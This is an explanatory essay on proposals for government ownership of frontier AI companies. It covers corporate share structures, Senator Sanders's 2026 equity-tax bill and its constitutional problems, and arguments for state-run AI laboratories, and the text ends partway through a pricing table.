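# Government ownership of frontier AI as a way to share its benefits

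## What it means for a government to own frontier AI

Under proposals for government ownership of frontier AI, a state would hold shares in the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, or own such systems outright, and use what they earn or produce to provide for everyone. The term frontier AI covers both the systems and the companies. Supporters disagree about how much ownership and control the state should have. Some would accept a few percent of the shares and no say in how a company operates, while others want the state to run the company itself.

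### Who builds it and who owns the builders

In the United States, private companies build frontier AI. The main ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (owned by the holding company Alphabet), Meta, and SpaceX (a rocket company that also develops AI). Each has many shareholders, but a small group or a single person controls it.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. After a reorganization in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the other 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. These percentages have since changed because the company has raised a lot of new money. Amazon committed $50 billion in February 2026, and SoftBank and Nvidia $30 billion each, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock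 new funding talks* (2026). The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. This power comes from special voting rights rather than the size of its stake.

Anthropic has separated financial ownership from control even more thoroughly. Its Class A shares carry a claim on profits and one vote each, its Class N shares carry the same claim but no vote, and three other classes carry control but have no financial value, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Under the terms of the company's stock-market listing, Amazon holds about 14.7% and Alphabet about 13.7%, but neither stake brings control. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust holds another that lets it elect and remove most of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

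Older technology companies reached a similar position by giving founders shares with ten votes each. Meta's founders hold 60.8% of its votes and Alphabet's hold 52.9%, but less than 20% of the economic value of either company, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). In 2026 most of the independent shareholders at both companies voted to move to one vote per share, but the founders outvoted them. Elon Musk controlled roughly 85% of the votes at SpaceX just before its listing, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*.

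Public bodies already own shares in AI companies. GIC, a state investment fund in Singapore, has reportedly put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic. The Equable Institute, a research nonprofit, estimates that US state and local pension funds hold between $578 billion and $707 billion of AI-related shares, or 9 to 11% of their assets, according to UA.News' *Пенсійні фонди мають до $706,6 млрд в акціях ШІ*. Those shares include chip makers such as Nvidia, and they fund pensions for public employees rather than an income for the whole population.

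### Income, votes and use

Ownership bundles together three rights, which the companies above have partly pulled apart.

The right to income is a claim on profits, whether the company pays them out or keeps them and the share price rises. The right to vote is a say in who sits on the board and, through the board, in what the company builds and whom it sells to. The right to use is the ability to run the AI system itself. In most industries this right would not be listed separately, because shareholders have little interest in operating the business themselves. It matters more for frontier AI because the system can do work that a government would otherwise pay people to do. A state with the right to run it could offer tutoring or medical advice directly, without first earning the money to buy them.

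An ordinary share in a company does not include the right to use the company's technology. Microsoft has that right at OpenAI under a separate agreement, which gives it intellectual property rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, as Chambers reports in *OpenAI restructures as public-benefit corporation and extends Microsoft partnership*. Microsoft therefore has a claim on OpenAI's income and can use its technology, but does not appoint its board.

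*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) draws similar distinctions between four meanings of "democratising" AI: wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits and a wider say in governance. Development here means the freedom to study and modify a system, and is best thought of as a strong form of use. The paper also points out that these aims can conflict. For example, a tool that helps pharmaceutical researchers find drugs can also find toxins, and a public with a real say over AI might well choose to keep such a tool away from most people.

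A right to income does not by itself give anyone money. The OpenAI Foundation's interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and its grants that year totaled about $41 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair, since the Foundation had held its shares in their present form for only two months. Still, a government fund would also have to choose between holding shares for growth, selling them, and waiting for the company to pay a dividend.

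### From a tax to a state laboratory

The possible arrangements run from almost no state involvement to complete ownership. They differ in which of the rights the state obtains.

| Arrangement | Income | Votes | Use of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on profits | A share of profits, when there are any | None | None |
| Small non-voting stake | In proportion to the stake | None | None, unless a contract adds it |
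| Large voting stake | In proportion to the stake | Yes, as far as the share class allows | Not automatic, but the state can press for it |
| Full nationalization | All | All | Yes |
| Laboratory founded by the state | Whatever the laboratory earns | All, in that laboratory only | Yes, for its own systems |

A tax on profits takes part of what companies earn without changing who owns them, but it collects nothing from a company that makes a loss. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, as the Fortune editor Nick Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). OpenAI's shareholders may still have grown very rich, because share prices reflect the profits that investors expect later. An equity tax, which a company pays in its own shares instead of cash, has drawn interest for this reason. It is legally a tax, but it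 makes the state a part-owner.

Seger and colleagues describe a voluntary alternative to the tax, called the "Windfall Clause." A company that signs it must donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceed a set share of the world's economic output, such as 1%. The clause doesn't require the state's involvement, but it depends on companies signing before they have the windfall.

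A small non-voting stake gives the state a share in a company's growth without a vote in its decisions. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) suggests holdings of 1, 2 or 5%, or warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price and so pay off only if the company does well. He would place them in a fund independent of the ministries that regulate AI companies or buy from them.

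A large voting stake also gives the state a say in the company, but how much depends on the share classes and any other rights that come with the stake. At Anthropic, for example, all Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so a government that acquired half of them would have about a quarter of the votes, and the trust would still choose most of the board. Legislators who wanted control to match ownership would have to override the company's voting rules as well as transfer the shares. A government can also have more control than its share of ownership would suggest. Chinese government investments in AI firms often give the state certain decision-making rights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

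Full nationalization means that the state takes over the whole company and runs it. The state gains all three rights but also has to pay the company's costs, which are large. OpenAI spent roughly $34 billion in 2025 on data centres and computing power, according to Gulf News. If the state founds its own laboratory instead, it avoids disputes with existing shareholders but has to find its own staff, chips and electricity. The private companies also keep operating, so the state owns one system among several and has no claim on what the others earn.

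A government can fund AI development without owning a laboratory. The French government funded the language model BLOOM, but more than 1,000 volunteer developers built it, and Hugging Face, a start-up, coordinated the project. Britain's £500 million AI fund, which dates from 2026, is a venture fund for domestic start-ups, so it gives the government stakes in companies rather than a laboratory of its own.

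Soft nationalization does not fit on the scale because it involves no ownership. The state gains control over a company through contracts, orders, licences and other pressure. This may give it much of the control that shareholder votes would, and perhaps use of the company's AI, but no claim on its income. Kalash also counts subsidies, export controls and security vetoes as nationalization and concludes that it has already begun, though it has not in the narrower sense of full state ownership.

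### Passing on the gains

A government that receives income from AI still has to get it to people, and it can do so in money or in kind.

Governments usually share money from the assets they own through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds shares and other assets and spends or pays out part of the return. A regular, equal payment from the fund to every resident or citizen is called a citizen dividend. It differs from the dividends that companies pay their shareholders, which would be one source of the fund's income. The standard example is Alaska, where the Permanent Fund pays eligible residents a dividend from investments originally funded by the state's natural resources.

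Payment in kind means that people receive the service itself. Kalash lists computing credits for universities and start-ups, AI tools for schools and hospitals, and retraining for workers. People can also benefit from a system without having access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug-discovery system that only a designated user may operate, while the medicines go to anyone who needs them.

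Giving people money lets them choose how to spend it, but what they can buy depends on prices. A dividend is of limited help to a tenant whose rent rises by the same amount. Providing a service meets a particular need more reliably, if officials choose the right service. Most proposals combine the two. For instance, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a half share with voting rights is meant to fund both dividend payments and housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The most ambitious aim is universal provision, which would guarantee everyone a standard of living through either money or services.

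### Why ownership would matter

The basic argument is that if machines replace labour, ownership decides who benefits. The income from production goes partly to workers and partly to owners of capital, and most people own little capital and live on wages. If machines do the work instead, the money that used to pay those wages goes to whoever owns the machines.

An imaginary firm sells services worth $100 million a year, pays $60 million in wages and keeps $40 million. It then replaces its staff with AI systems that cost $20 million a year to rent. If its prices stay the same, the firm now keeps $80 million, the AI company receives $20 million, and the workers receive nothing. Owners used to get 40% of the income and now get all of it. The state also loses the tax it collected on those wages. The economist Kenneth Rogoff has warned, according to a June 2026 Reuters column, that governments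 without a place in the AI supply chain may face mass job losses and lack the tax revenue to deal with them.

Almost every step of the argument is open to dispute, beginning with the claim that AI will replace labour. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no evidence of widespread labour-market disruption attributable to AI, and it called the size and timing of any transformation uncertain. There are signs of narrower disruption. Lichtenberg reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by roughly 20% from its 2024 peak, but he also notes that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. The argument is mainly about what may happen, and a government that waited for proof might have to pay much more for its shares.

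It is also unclear which owners would gain. In the example, most of the extra income went to the firm that used AI rather than the company that built it, so a state with shares only in the builder would have missed most of it. If rival firms had also used AI and cut their prices, customers would have gained instead.

A central concept here is economic rent, which is income above what is needed to keep an asset in use. If an AI company would keep its systems running for $10 billion a year, but earns $15 billion because nobody else offers anything as good, the extra $5 billion is rent. A state can in principle take rent without reducing output, but rent is hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment. The large US technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and owners who expect the state to take everything above running costs will not build more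 data centres.

A state can tax the income of machines it does not own, so "ownership decides" is too strong. The case for ownership therefore has to be that taxes would reach too little of the gain or come too late, or that income without voting rights is not enough.

Some supporters make another argument, which does not depend on job losses. AI systems learned from books, code, art and conversation that generations of people produced, and these supporters argue that the public is owed a return on its contribution. Sanders makes this argument, and Seger and colleagues list such compensation among the reasons for sharing profits. The argument supports paying people something, but it does not settle how much, or whether the state should hold the shares.

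### The idea in US politics in 2026

Government ownership of frontier AI was a fringe subject in the United States until 2026. In April, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in AI-driven growth. On 2 June, Sanders announced his bill, and three days later President Donald Trump said that the government might take stakes in AI companies and spoke of a "partnership". By July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5% of its shares, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). When TIME asked Trump in the autumn about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A socialist senator, a Republican president and the head of a leading AI company had all supported some form of public stake, but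 they meant very different things by it. The positions differ on three questions: whether the money would be enough to provide for everyone, whether state ownership concentrates or spreads power, and who would decide how to share the gains.

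## The case for a half share with votes

Senator Sanders's bill would give the public half of the shares in every large AI company and the votes attached to them. Its supporters argue that AI companies built their systems from everyone's writing and work, and so owe the public part of the wealth and a say in what the companies do. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a June 2026 essay for The New York Times, Sanders calls this accumulated knowledge a public resource "far more valuable than oil". When he presented the bill, he told reporters that AI rests on the work of millions of people, including their tweets, according to Fortune (2026).

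### A tax paid in shares

The bill follows a proposal by two American law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz. In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), they propose that companies that own generative AI (systems that produce text, images, music or code) pay a one-time tax in their own shares. The tax is meant to remedy four harms: the use of creative work without permission, job losses, discrimination by AI systems, and the concentration of wealth.

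Most of their evidence concerns copying. Developers rarely disclose what they train on, but the authors cite a Norwegian study in which language models did better when their training data included copyrighted works than when it came only from the public domain. Copyright holders had filed about 50 lawsuits against AI developers by October 2025. Anthropic settled one of them for $1.5 billion over pirated copies of roughly half a million books, or about $3,000 a book. The authors reason that, because there are more than a billion websites, similar claims could reach hundreds of billions of dollars or even exceed a trillion. This extrapolation is weak because the settlement concerned books from pirate sources, whereas most web pages were open for anyone to read, and few of their writers ever registered a copyright.

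The authors argue that a public stake would give displaced workers part ownership of the technology that displaced them. They also point to AI systems that have given biased recommendations in hiring, lending and policing, and they expect a public shareholder to push companies to fix this. They fear that a handful of firms will turn their wealth into political power. They want votes as well as money because money could compensate for the copying and the lost jobs but would do little about biased systems or political power.

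They considered simpler remedies. Under a compulsory licence, developers could train on any work in return for a set fee, as musicians can already record a cover of any song. But the people owed the fee would be hard to find, because much of the training data came from ordinary users of sites such as Reddit and YouTube, and no register lists them. A levy on copying would be easier to collect, but the American levy on digital recording devices and blank media brings in less than $1 million a year for rights holders. Neither remedy would give anything to a truck driver who loses a job to AI.

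A tax paid in shares has several advantages over one paid in cash, besides reaching companies that make losses. The company does not need cash to pay it. Foreign investors bear their part of the cost, because new shares dilute everyone's holding. For example, if a Saudi state fund owns part of an American AI company, the United States cannot easily tax the fund, but it can shrink the fund's stake. And the tax office does not need to know what a company is worth to take a tenth of it, as Bearer-Friend explained in an interview for Tax Notes' *Taxing Generative AI*. At first, this spares the government the valuation disputes that trouble wealth taxes, but Sanders's bill sets the yearly payout at 5% of the fund's market value, so the Treasury would later have to value unlisted companies.

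Bearer-Friend and Polcz leave open what kind of shares a company should hand over. It could issue more of each class it already has, which is simple but gives the public different rights at different companies. It could move its AI into a separate entity and hand over part of that, so the public does not also acquire an interest in, say, a grocery business, but the parent company could manipulate the entity's value. Or the law could prescribe a new type of share with fixed rights to profits, votes and board seats.

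The government could then distribute the shares to the public or keep them in a fund. Distribution would make the benefit visible, but millions of small shareholders would rarely vote and could not easily act together. The authors therefore think a fund, modeled on public pension funds, could have more influence. They acknowledge that public funds often earn less than private ones but accept this because profit is only one of their aims.

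Polcz and Bearer-Friend's article rules out a controlling interest, and in the interview Bearer-Friend used 10% as a hypothetical rate. They nevertheless welcomed the Sanders bill, which they say in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* took up their framework. They reject the voluntary 5% stake that OpenAI has discussed with the Trump administration. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* calls such deals a form of corruption, in which companies give up shares to stall regulation. It adds that a later administration could undo a contract without asking the public. A statute would be harder to undo and would apply to every company on the same terms.

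### Which companies would pay

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, or S. 4825, applies to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. It counts four kinds of business:

- AI services, meaning the development, distribution or sale of a model whose training took at least 10^25 calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The Treasury would adjust this number every year as training methods improve.
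- AI data centres. A site qualifies if companies use it to develop or run AI at scale. It also qualifies if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts for a single rack of servers.
- AI computing infrastructure, which covers chips, computers, and networking and storage equipment bound for AI data centres or for training and running models at scale.
- Advanced robotics, meaning machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial tasks with some independence from human control.

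The bill would apply to far more companies than OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX among those that would have to give up half. But the bill does not cover companies that only use AI. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with a rented model would keep all its shares, even if it made more from the change than the model's developer did.

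The tax applies in full above $200 million in AI receipts, so a company with $201 million owes half of itself, while one with $199 million owes nothing. To stop companies from evading this threshold, the bill adds up the receipts of related firms and requires large buyers of AI to report their purchases to the tax authorities. The threshold for buyers is $25 million, according to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. A company that moved its legal home abroad would still owe the tax if its managers and a substantial part of its business stayed in the United States, or if its old shareholders still owned most of it.

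Companies that combine AI with other business would have to split within 90 days. The AI company could not own or lend to a non-AI business, share directors or officers with one, or enter a joint venture with one. It also could not be "held by" an entity in any other line of business. Read literally, that rule would force Amazon and Alphabet to give up their stakes in Anthropic, and it might stop an insurance company from owning AI shares. The tax would be due at the 90-day deadline whether or not the split was finished.

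Separating AI business from other business may be harder than meeting the deadline. Google uses AI in its search engine, and Amazon uses it in its warehouses. Axios compares the task to separating online from offline business in 1998, shortly before the two became impossible to tell apart.

### How the shares change hands

A company would pay the tax by issuing new shares. It could not buy back existing shares and hand those over instead, and a limit in its charter on the number of shares would not exempt it.

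Suppose a company has 100 shares and an investor owns 10 of them. The company issues 100 new shares to the public fund, which then owns 100 of 200. The investor still has 10 shares, but their stake in the company falls from 10% to 5%. If the company is worth $1 billion both before and after the tax, the value of that stake falls from $100 million to $50 million.

The tax applies again whenever the company issues more shares, including to employees. If it issues 20 shares to employees, it owes the fund another 20.

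| Stage | Total shares | Public fund | Original owners together | Investor with 10 shares | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 100 | 0% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| After the tax | 200 | 50% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| 20 shares go to staff | 220 | 45.5% | 45.5% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 20 more go to the fund | 240 | 50% | 41.7% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

The fund always returns to 50%, so the private owners bear all the dilution. This matters most when a company sells shares to raise money. If it raises $10 billion from new investors at a fair price, the fund's half becomes worth $5 billion more, although the fund has paid nothing. The earlier private owners lose that $5 billion. At a frontier company that raises tens of billions a year, private owners would take such a loss in every funding round, and the effect on investment is one of the main objections to state ownership.

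Ordinary savers would also lose, because many Americans own AI shares through retirement accounts and public pension funds. The tax would therefore take from people it is meant to help, a concern Axios raises, but most of them would get something back. A saver with $10,000 in affected shares would lose about $5,000 and, on Sanders's estimate, receive about $1,000 a year. Ignoring any growth in the shares, that saver would be ahead after five years if the payments arrived. Someone with $500,000 in such shares would lose about $250,000 and probably never recover it.

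### What the votes would do

The fund would receive half of every class of share, including the classes that founders use to keep control. If Meta's separated AI business kept the company's current share structure, the founders' portion of the votes would fall from 60.8% to 30.4%, and the fund would have 50%.

The result at Anthropic is much less clear, because the founders' voting power and the trust's power over the board each rest on a single special share. The bill would apparently require Anthropic to issue a duplicate of each to the fund. The fund and the trust would then have the same right to choose a majority of the directors, and the bill does not settle whose choice would prevail.

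Half of the votes is formally enough to block a decision but not quite enough to force one. In practice it would usually be enough for both, since some other shareholders never vote. In his essay, Sanders promised "equal representation" on each board, but the bill goes further and directs the fund to win as many seats as its votes allow.

The president would nominate a seven-member commission from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the commission would cast the votes and pick the directors. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These duties do not mention discrimination, one of the four harms in the original proposal.

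Company directors normally have to serve the company and its shareholders, who can sue them if they do not. The Senate bill lifts this duty for the public directors. They may pursue the five goals even when these conflict with the financial interests of the company or its other owners, and nobody can sue them or the board for it. A public director could, for example, vote to delay a profitable model because it had failed a safety test. Sanders told Roll Call that the public needs the ability "to stand up and say no", and suggested that the commission could stop decisions that would lead to widespread job losses.

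This is in tension with the other half of the case. If the directors stop a company from selling systems that replace workers, there is less profit to share with the workers. A supporter can answer that owners often make such trade-offs, and that the public may be better off losing some income to keep its jobs. But then the fund's income would be a poor measure of its success, and the commission would need another way to decide how much profit to give up, since the bill lists the goals without ranking them.

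The proposal tries to make decisions visible by requiring the commission to publish its votes every quarter and a report on its directors' main positions every year, leaving out confidential company information. The commission also could not use its votes to coordinate rival companies. That rule would be difficult to police, because the commission would choose directors at all of them and give them the same goals.

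### Losses and penalties

In an interview for AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), Sanders said the public would lose nothing even if the AI bubble burst. He is right that the government could not lose money on the purchase, because it would pay nothing for the shares. But a crash would still hurt people and programmes that had come to depend on the payments.

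The bill forbids the fund from using its money to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could still pay for a rescue with ordinary taxes. It might be more tempted to do so if every voter received a payment that depended on these companies.

A company that handed over too few shares would face a penalty based on a rate of 60%. The company with 100 shares would have to issue 150 new ones to give the public a 60% stake, leaving the investor with 4%. The penalty for failing to file a tax return is $1 million, which is trivial for companies of this size, so the higher rate is the main deterrent.

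### Does contributing to AI make people its owners?

The argument from collective knowledge starts from the fact that language models would not exist without the writing of millions of people. Bearer-Friend and Polcz conclude that because the models would be worthless without the public's data, the public is entitled to the rewards through co-ownership.

But the same is true of the chips, the electricity and the engineers. If the suppliers of each indispensable input were owed half of the company, their shares would add up to more than the whole. Suppliers of an indispensable input deserve something, but its being indispensable doesn't determine how much. The two professors more or less accept this. They treat the rate as a political choice, to be set high enough to compensate people and give them a voice, but low enough not to drive away investment.

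Suppliers don't usually become owners either. A steelmaker that sells steel to a car company has no claim on the cars. The obvious reply is that the steelmaker, unlike most writers, agreed to the sale and was paid. The usual remedy for using property without permission is damages, which can take the form of shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite the settlement in which Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, gave the injured class a 23% stake. This is the best precedent for compensating unauthorised use with ownership. But it settled the legal claims of identifiable people against one company, and does not show that everyone has such a claim against the whole industry. If courts find that training on published work is lawful, the claim will have to be a moral one.

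Sanders's comparison with oil has a similar gap. The Cato Institute analyst Tad DeHaven argues in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Alaska and Norway set up funds with revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. No government owned the contents of the internet. Knowledge also differs from oil because using it does not deplete it. A novelist whose books train a model still has the books, and may be worse off only because the model now competes with the novelist's new books. The main harm may therefore come from competition rather than copying, which brings the argument back to jobs.

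The tax would also reach companies that the argument does not cover. Chip makers and warehouse robot companies did not copy anyone's novels, but they would give up half their shares, as would a developer that had licensed all its training data. One could defend taxing these companies because they profit from the boom or because their products replace workers. Those may be good reasons, but they are separate from the argument about copying, and they apply to many other industries. In *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms*, the Washington Free Beacon asked Polcz why job losses should justify a 50% tax on AI and not on electric vehicles.

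The case for equal payments is stronger. Nobody can trace the value of a particular forum post through a model, and any attempt would probably reward the people with the best records and lawyers. Equal payments would give a prolific author the same amount as a child who has never posted a word, but if people are owed for their contributions and nobody can work out how much each is owed, an equal division is a reasonable approximation.

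It is much harder to explain why the division should stop at the American border. The bill's findings state that AI draws on the knowledge of humanity and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", yet the money goes to people in the United States. The Norwegian writers whose work improved the models in the study above would get nothing. In *Harpaz Reviews Bearer-Friend & Polcz’s Sharing the Algorithm*, Harpaz suggests that the professors should say more about who the beneficiaries would be.

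If the argument from collective knowledge is right, it supports a fund that pays people everywhere, or at least one that sets aside a large part for people abroad, and the bill does neither. A supporter could reply that Congress can tax only companies within its reach and answers only to Americans, and that other countries are free to make their own claims. The limits on Congress explain why the United States would have to collect the tax, but not why it should keep all the proceeds. Other countries also couldn't make the same claim to ownership, because many countries can each tax some of a company's profits, but they can't each take half of the company and half of the votes.

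Giving the public votes needs its own justification, because being owed money does not normally give someone a vote. Sanders's better argument is that AI will affect everyone's work, children and safety, and that people should have a voice in decisions that affect them so deeply. This argument doesn't depend on who wrote the training data, but its supporters have to explain why ordinary regulation would not be enough. Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that owners can see inside a company and act before harm occurs, while regulators often react afterwards. That is an advantage of board seats, though a law could also give regulators access to a company's plans and systems without transferring any shares.

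### A tax or a taking?

The companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill in court, as the Congressional Research Service notes. They would have two main arguments.

One objection is that the government would be taking private property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows this only for public use and with just compensation, which generally means the market price. If the courts applied that rule, the government would have to pay for shares that Sanders values at nearly $7 trillion, which would make the plan pointless. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, made this argument two weeks before the bill appeared.

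Supporters reply that every tax takes property without compensation, and that the Constitution gives Congress broad power to tax for the general welfare. A tax also does not have to be paid in money. In *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster businesses paid in shells, which the state used to restore the oyster beds. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that the government would not seize anyone's existing shares, since the company would issue new ones.

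That last point is weak. If the government confiscated half of each investor's shares, the investor with 10 out of 100 would keep 5 out of 100. Under the bill, the same investor has 10 out of 200. Both are 5%, and a court that looked at the substance would see little difference.

The oyster case helps more, but it has limits. Oyster shells are interchangeable, and courts have more readily treated a demand as a tax when it is for interchangeable things than when it is for something specific. The professors argue that people in finance often treat publicly traded shares like cash, but they admit that no court has tested the point. Shares in an unlisted company are less like cash, and a special share that controls a board is not like cash at all. The professors' own version, with a small stake and no control, would be easier to defend than the bill.

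The bill's other features resemble both a tax and a taking. A tax usually falls on a broad group and pays for general purposes, while a taking singles out particular owners or property. The bill defines its targets by general criteria and spends the money on the whole population, but it falls on one industry and takes a half share. Tax law scholar Glogower (2024) argues that limits on the taxing power depend on factors such as who pays and how severe the burden is, rather than on what lawmakers call the tax. On that view, the 50% rate is itself a legal risk.

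The other challenge is that this is a direct tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population, so a state with 10% of the population would have to supply 10% of the revenue, even if it had no AI companies. A tax on AI shares could not work that way. Opponents of wealth taxes rely on the same rule, as the Federalist Society's *Would a Wealth Tax Pass Constitutional Muster?* explains. Income taxes and excises (taxes on an activity or a product) are exempt.

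The bill calls its tax an excise on "systemically important AI activity", and a company does become liable by carrying on an AI business. But the amount depends on the company's shares, not on how much AI it sells, so it looks like a tax on property. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede in a footnote that courts or economists are likely to see it as one in its economic effect. They rely instead on uncertainty about what counts as a direct tax. The Supreme Court could have clarified the limits of the taxing power in *Moore v. United States* (2024) but decided the case narrowly, and *The Constitution and Public Finance* (2026) describes these questions as still open. A supporter can therefore say that no precedent clearly forbids the tax, but could not safely promise that it would survive a legal challenge.

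### The bill after the November elections

Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 without co-sponsors. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Finance the same day, the last action that BillTrack50 (2026) lists. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but they do not take control until January 2027. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed expires then, so Sanders would have to introduce his again. The new bill would need a majority that includes Democrats who did not co-sponsor the first, and either President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Trump likes the idea of a public stake, but he has been working on one that companies would give voluntarily.

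## The case for laboratories run by the state

Senator Sanders's bill would put public directors on the boards of AI companies, but the companies would still have to sell their products at a profit. Some writers think the state should instead run the laboratories itself and supply AI as a public service. People would then benefit mainly by using the systems, whether or not the laboratories made money.

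### A national laboratory and a utility

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that the US government take over the two companies if investors conclude that they will never earn enough. They expect investors to reach that conclusion because a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. The leading models also perform much alike, which holds prices down, and open-source and Chinese developers give away models that are only a few months behind. Yet many people use the two companies' products and would miss them.

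The government would split the companies' work in two. Research would continue in something like a national laboratory, with money and oversight from Congress. The computing side, which runs finished models for users, would work like a public water or electricity company. Local or regional bodies would own it, and regulators would balance low fees against the need to pay for new equipment. The models would be open, carry no advertising and be trained only on licensed data. A public programme could also avoid some of the duplicate training runs that rival companies pay for.

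Investors have so far been willing to fund the companies. According to the opinion essay *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026), Anthropic priced its first public share sale at $81.3 billion on 18 November 2026, the largest on record. AI shares fell sharply that autumn, but a company that can raise that much does not need the state to rescue it.

If free models made these laboratories unprofitable, the government could buy them cheaply, but they would earn nothing to pay out as a citizen dividend. The case for rescuing them would also be weaker, because a public agency could run a free model without buying a company. Supporters can answer that someone has to pay to train the next model, and that American schools and hospitals should not depend on Chinese companies continuing to give theirs away.

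Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more simply from the same scenario that if taxpayers rescue the industry, they should own it. Kalash fears that a public stake could become a hidden rescue, in which taxpayers take the losses after private investors have taken the gains. He proposes that governments negotiate protections in advance, such as requiring companies to keep AI running in critical public services and to deposit essential model infrastructure with a third party. These protections would preserve the service if a company failed, and would cost far less than buying the company.

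### Danger and the profit motive

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants AI companies nationalized now, without waiting for a crash. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few very rich men. He cites an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also cites an Anthropic-backed draft bill that would let regulators block a model if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Ackerman reads this as permission to harm up to 50, which is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a product in advance does not make smaller harms legal.

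In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman adds that the owners should receive nothing, unlike the French owners whom the state paid heavily for their companies in the 1980s. The constitutional objection to Senator Sanders's bill would apply more strongly to such a seizure, because Ackerman does not present it as a tax.

The danger of frontier AI is a better argument for the state controlling it than for the state providing it to the public. If a system is comparable to a weapon of mass destruction, the state should probably not offer it to everyone. Changing the owner does not make the system safer either, and a government racing against China would have its own reasons to take risks. Ackerman can fairly reply that voters can remove a government but not the head of OpenAI.

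O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object to the profit motive itself in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should pursue wellbeing within environmental limits rather than a larger economy. They argue that companies competing for profit will build AI to serve that end, and that redistributing income leaves the underlying differences in wealth and power in place. They suggest turning the main laboratories into collectively owned nonprofits. Because AI affects all of humanity, they also see a strong case for nationalizing its development, or for an international laboratory like CERN, the physics centre that European governments run together.

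An international laboratory fits their reasoning best, since a nationalized one would still compete with those of other countries. It would also give people outside the United States a claim on the benefits, which Senator Sanders's bill does not. A nonprofit laboratory looks like a weaker option, because a nonprofit already controls OpenAI, which still competes with other laboratories.

O'Neill and colleagues would also supply less AI than Schneier and Sanders would. They favour caps on the energy or computing that AI may use, and they prefer specialized tools to systems that act on their own. They would rather spend the gains on guaranteed jobs in fields such as education and mental health than on a basic income, which they fear would leave people without a purpose.

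### Why a public owner could charge less

Once a laboratory has trained a model, serving another user costs little beyond electricity and time on its chips. A price above this running cost keeps out people who would pay what it costs to serve them. A private company needs a higher price to recover the cost of training, but a public owner can charge the running cost and pay for training out of taxes.

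Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and stays in use for a year, and serving one user for that year costs $50. At a price of $200, 100 million people subscribe, and each $1 cut in the price adds another million subscribers.

| | Private company | Public owner charging the running cost | Public owner breaking even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per year | $200 | $50 | $100 |
| Users | 100 million | 250 million | 200 million |
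| Revenue | $20 billion | $12.5 billion | $20 billion |
| Cost of serving users | $5 billion | $12.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Cost of training | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Result | $5 billion profit | $10 billion loss | No profit or loss |

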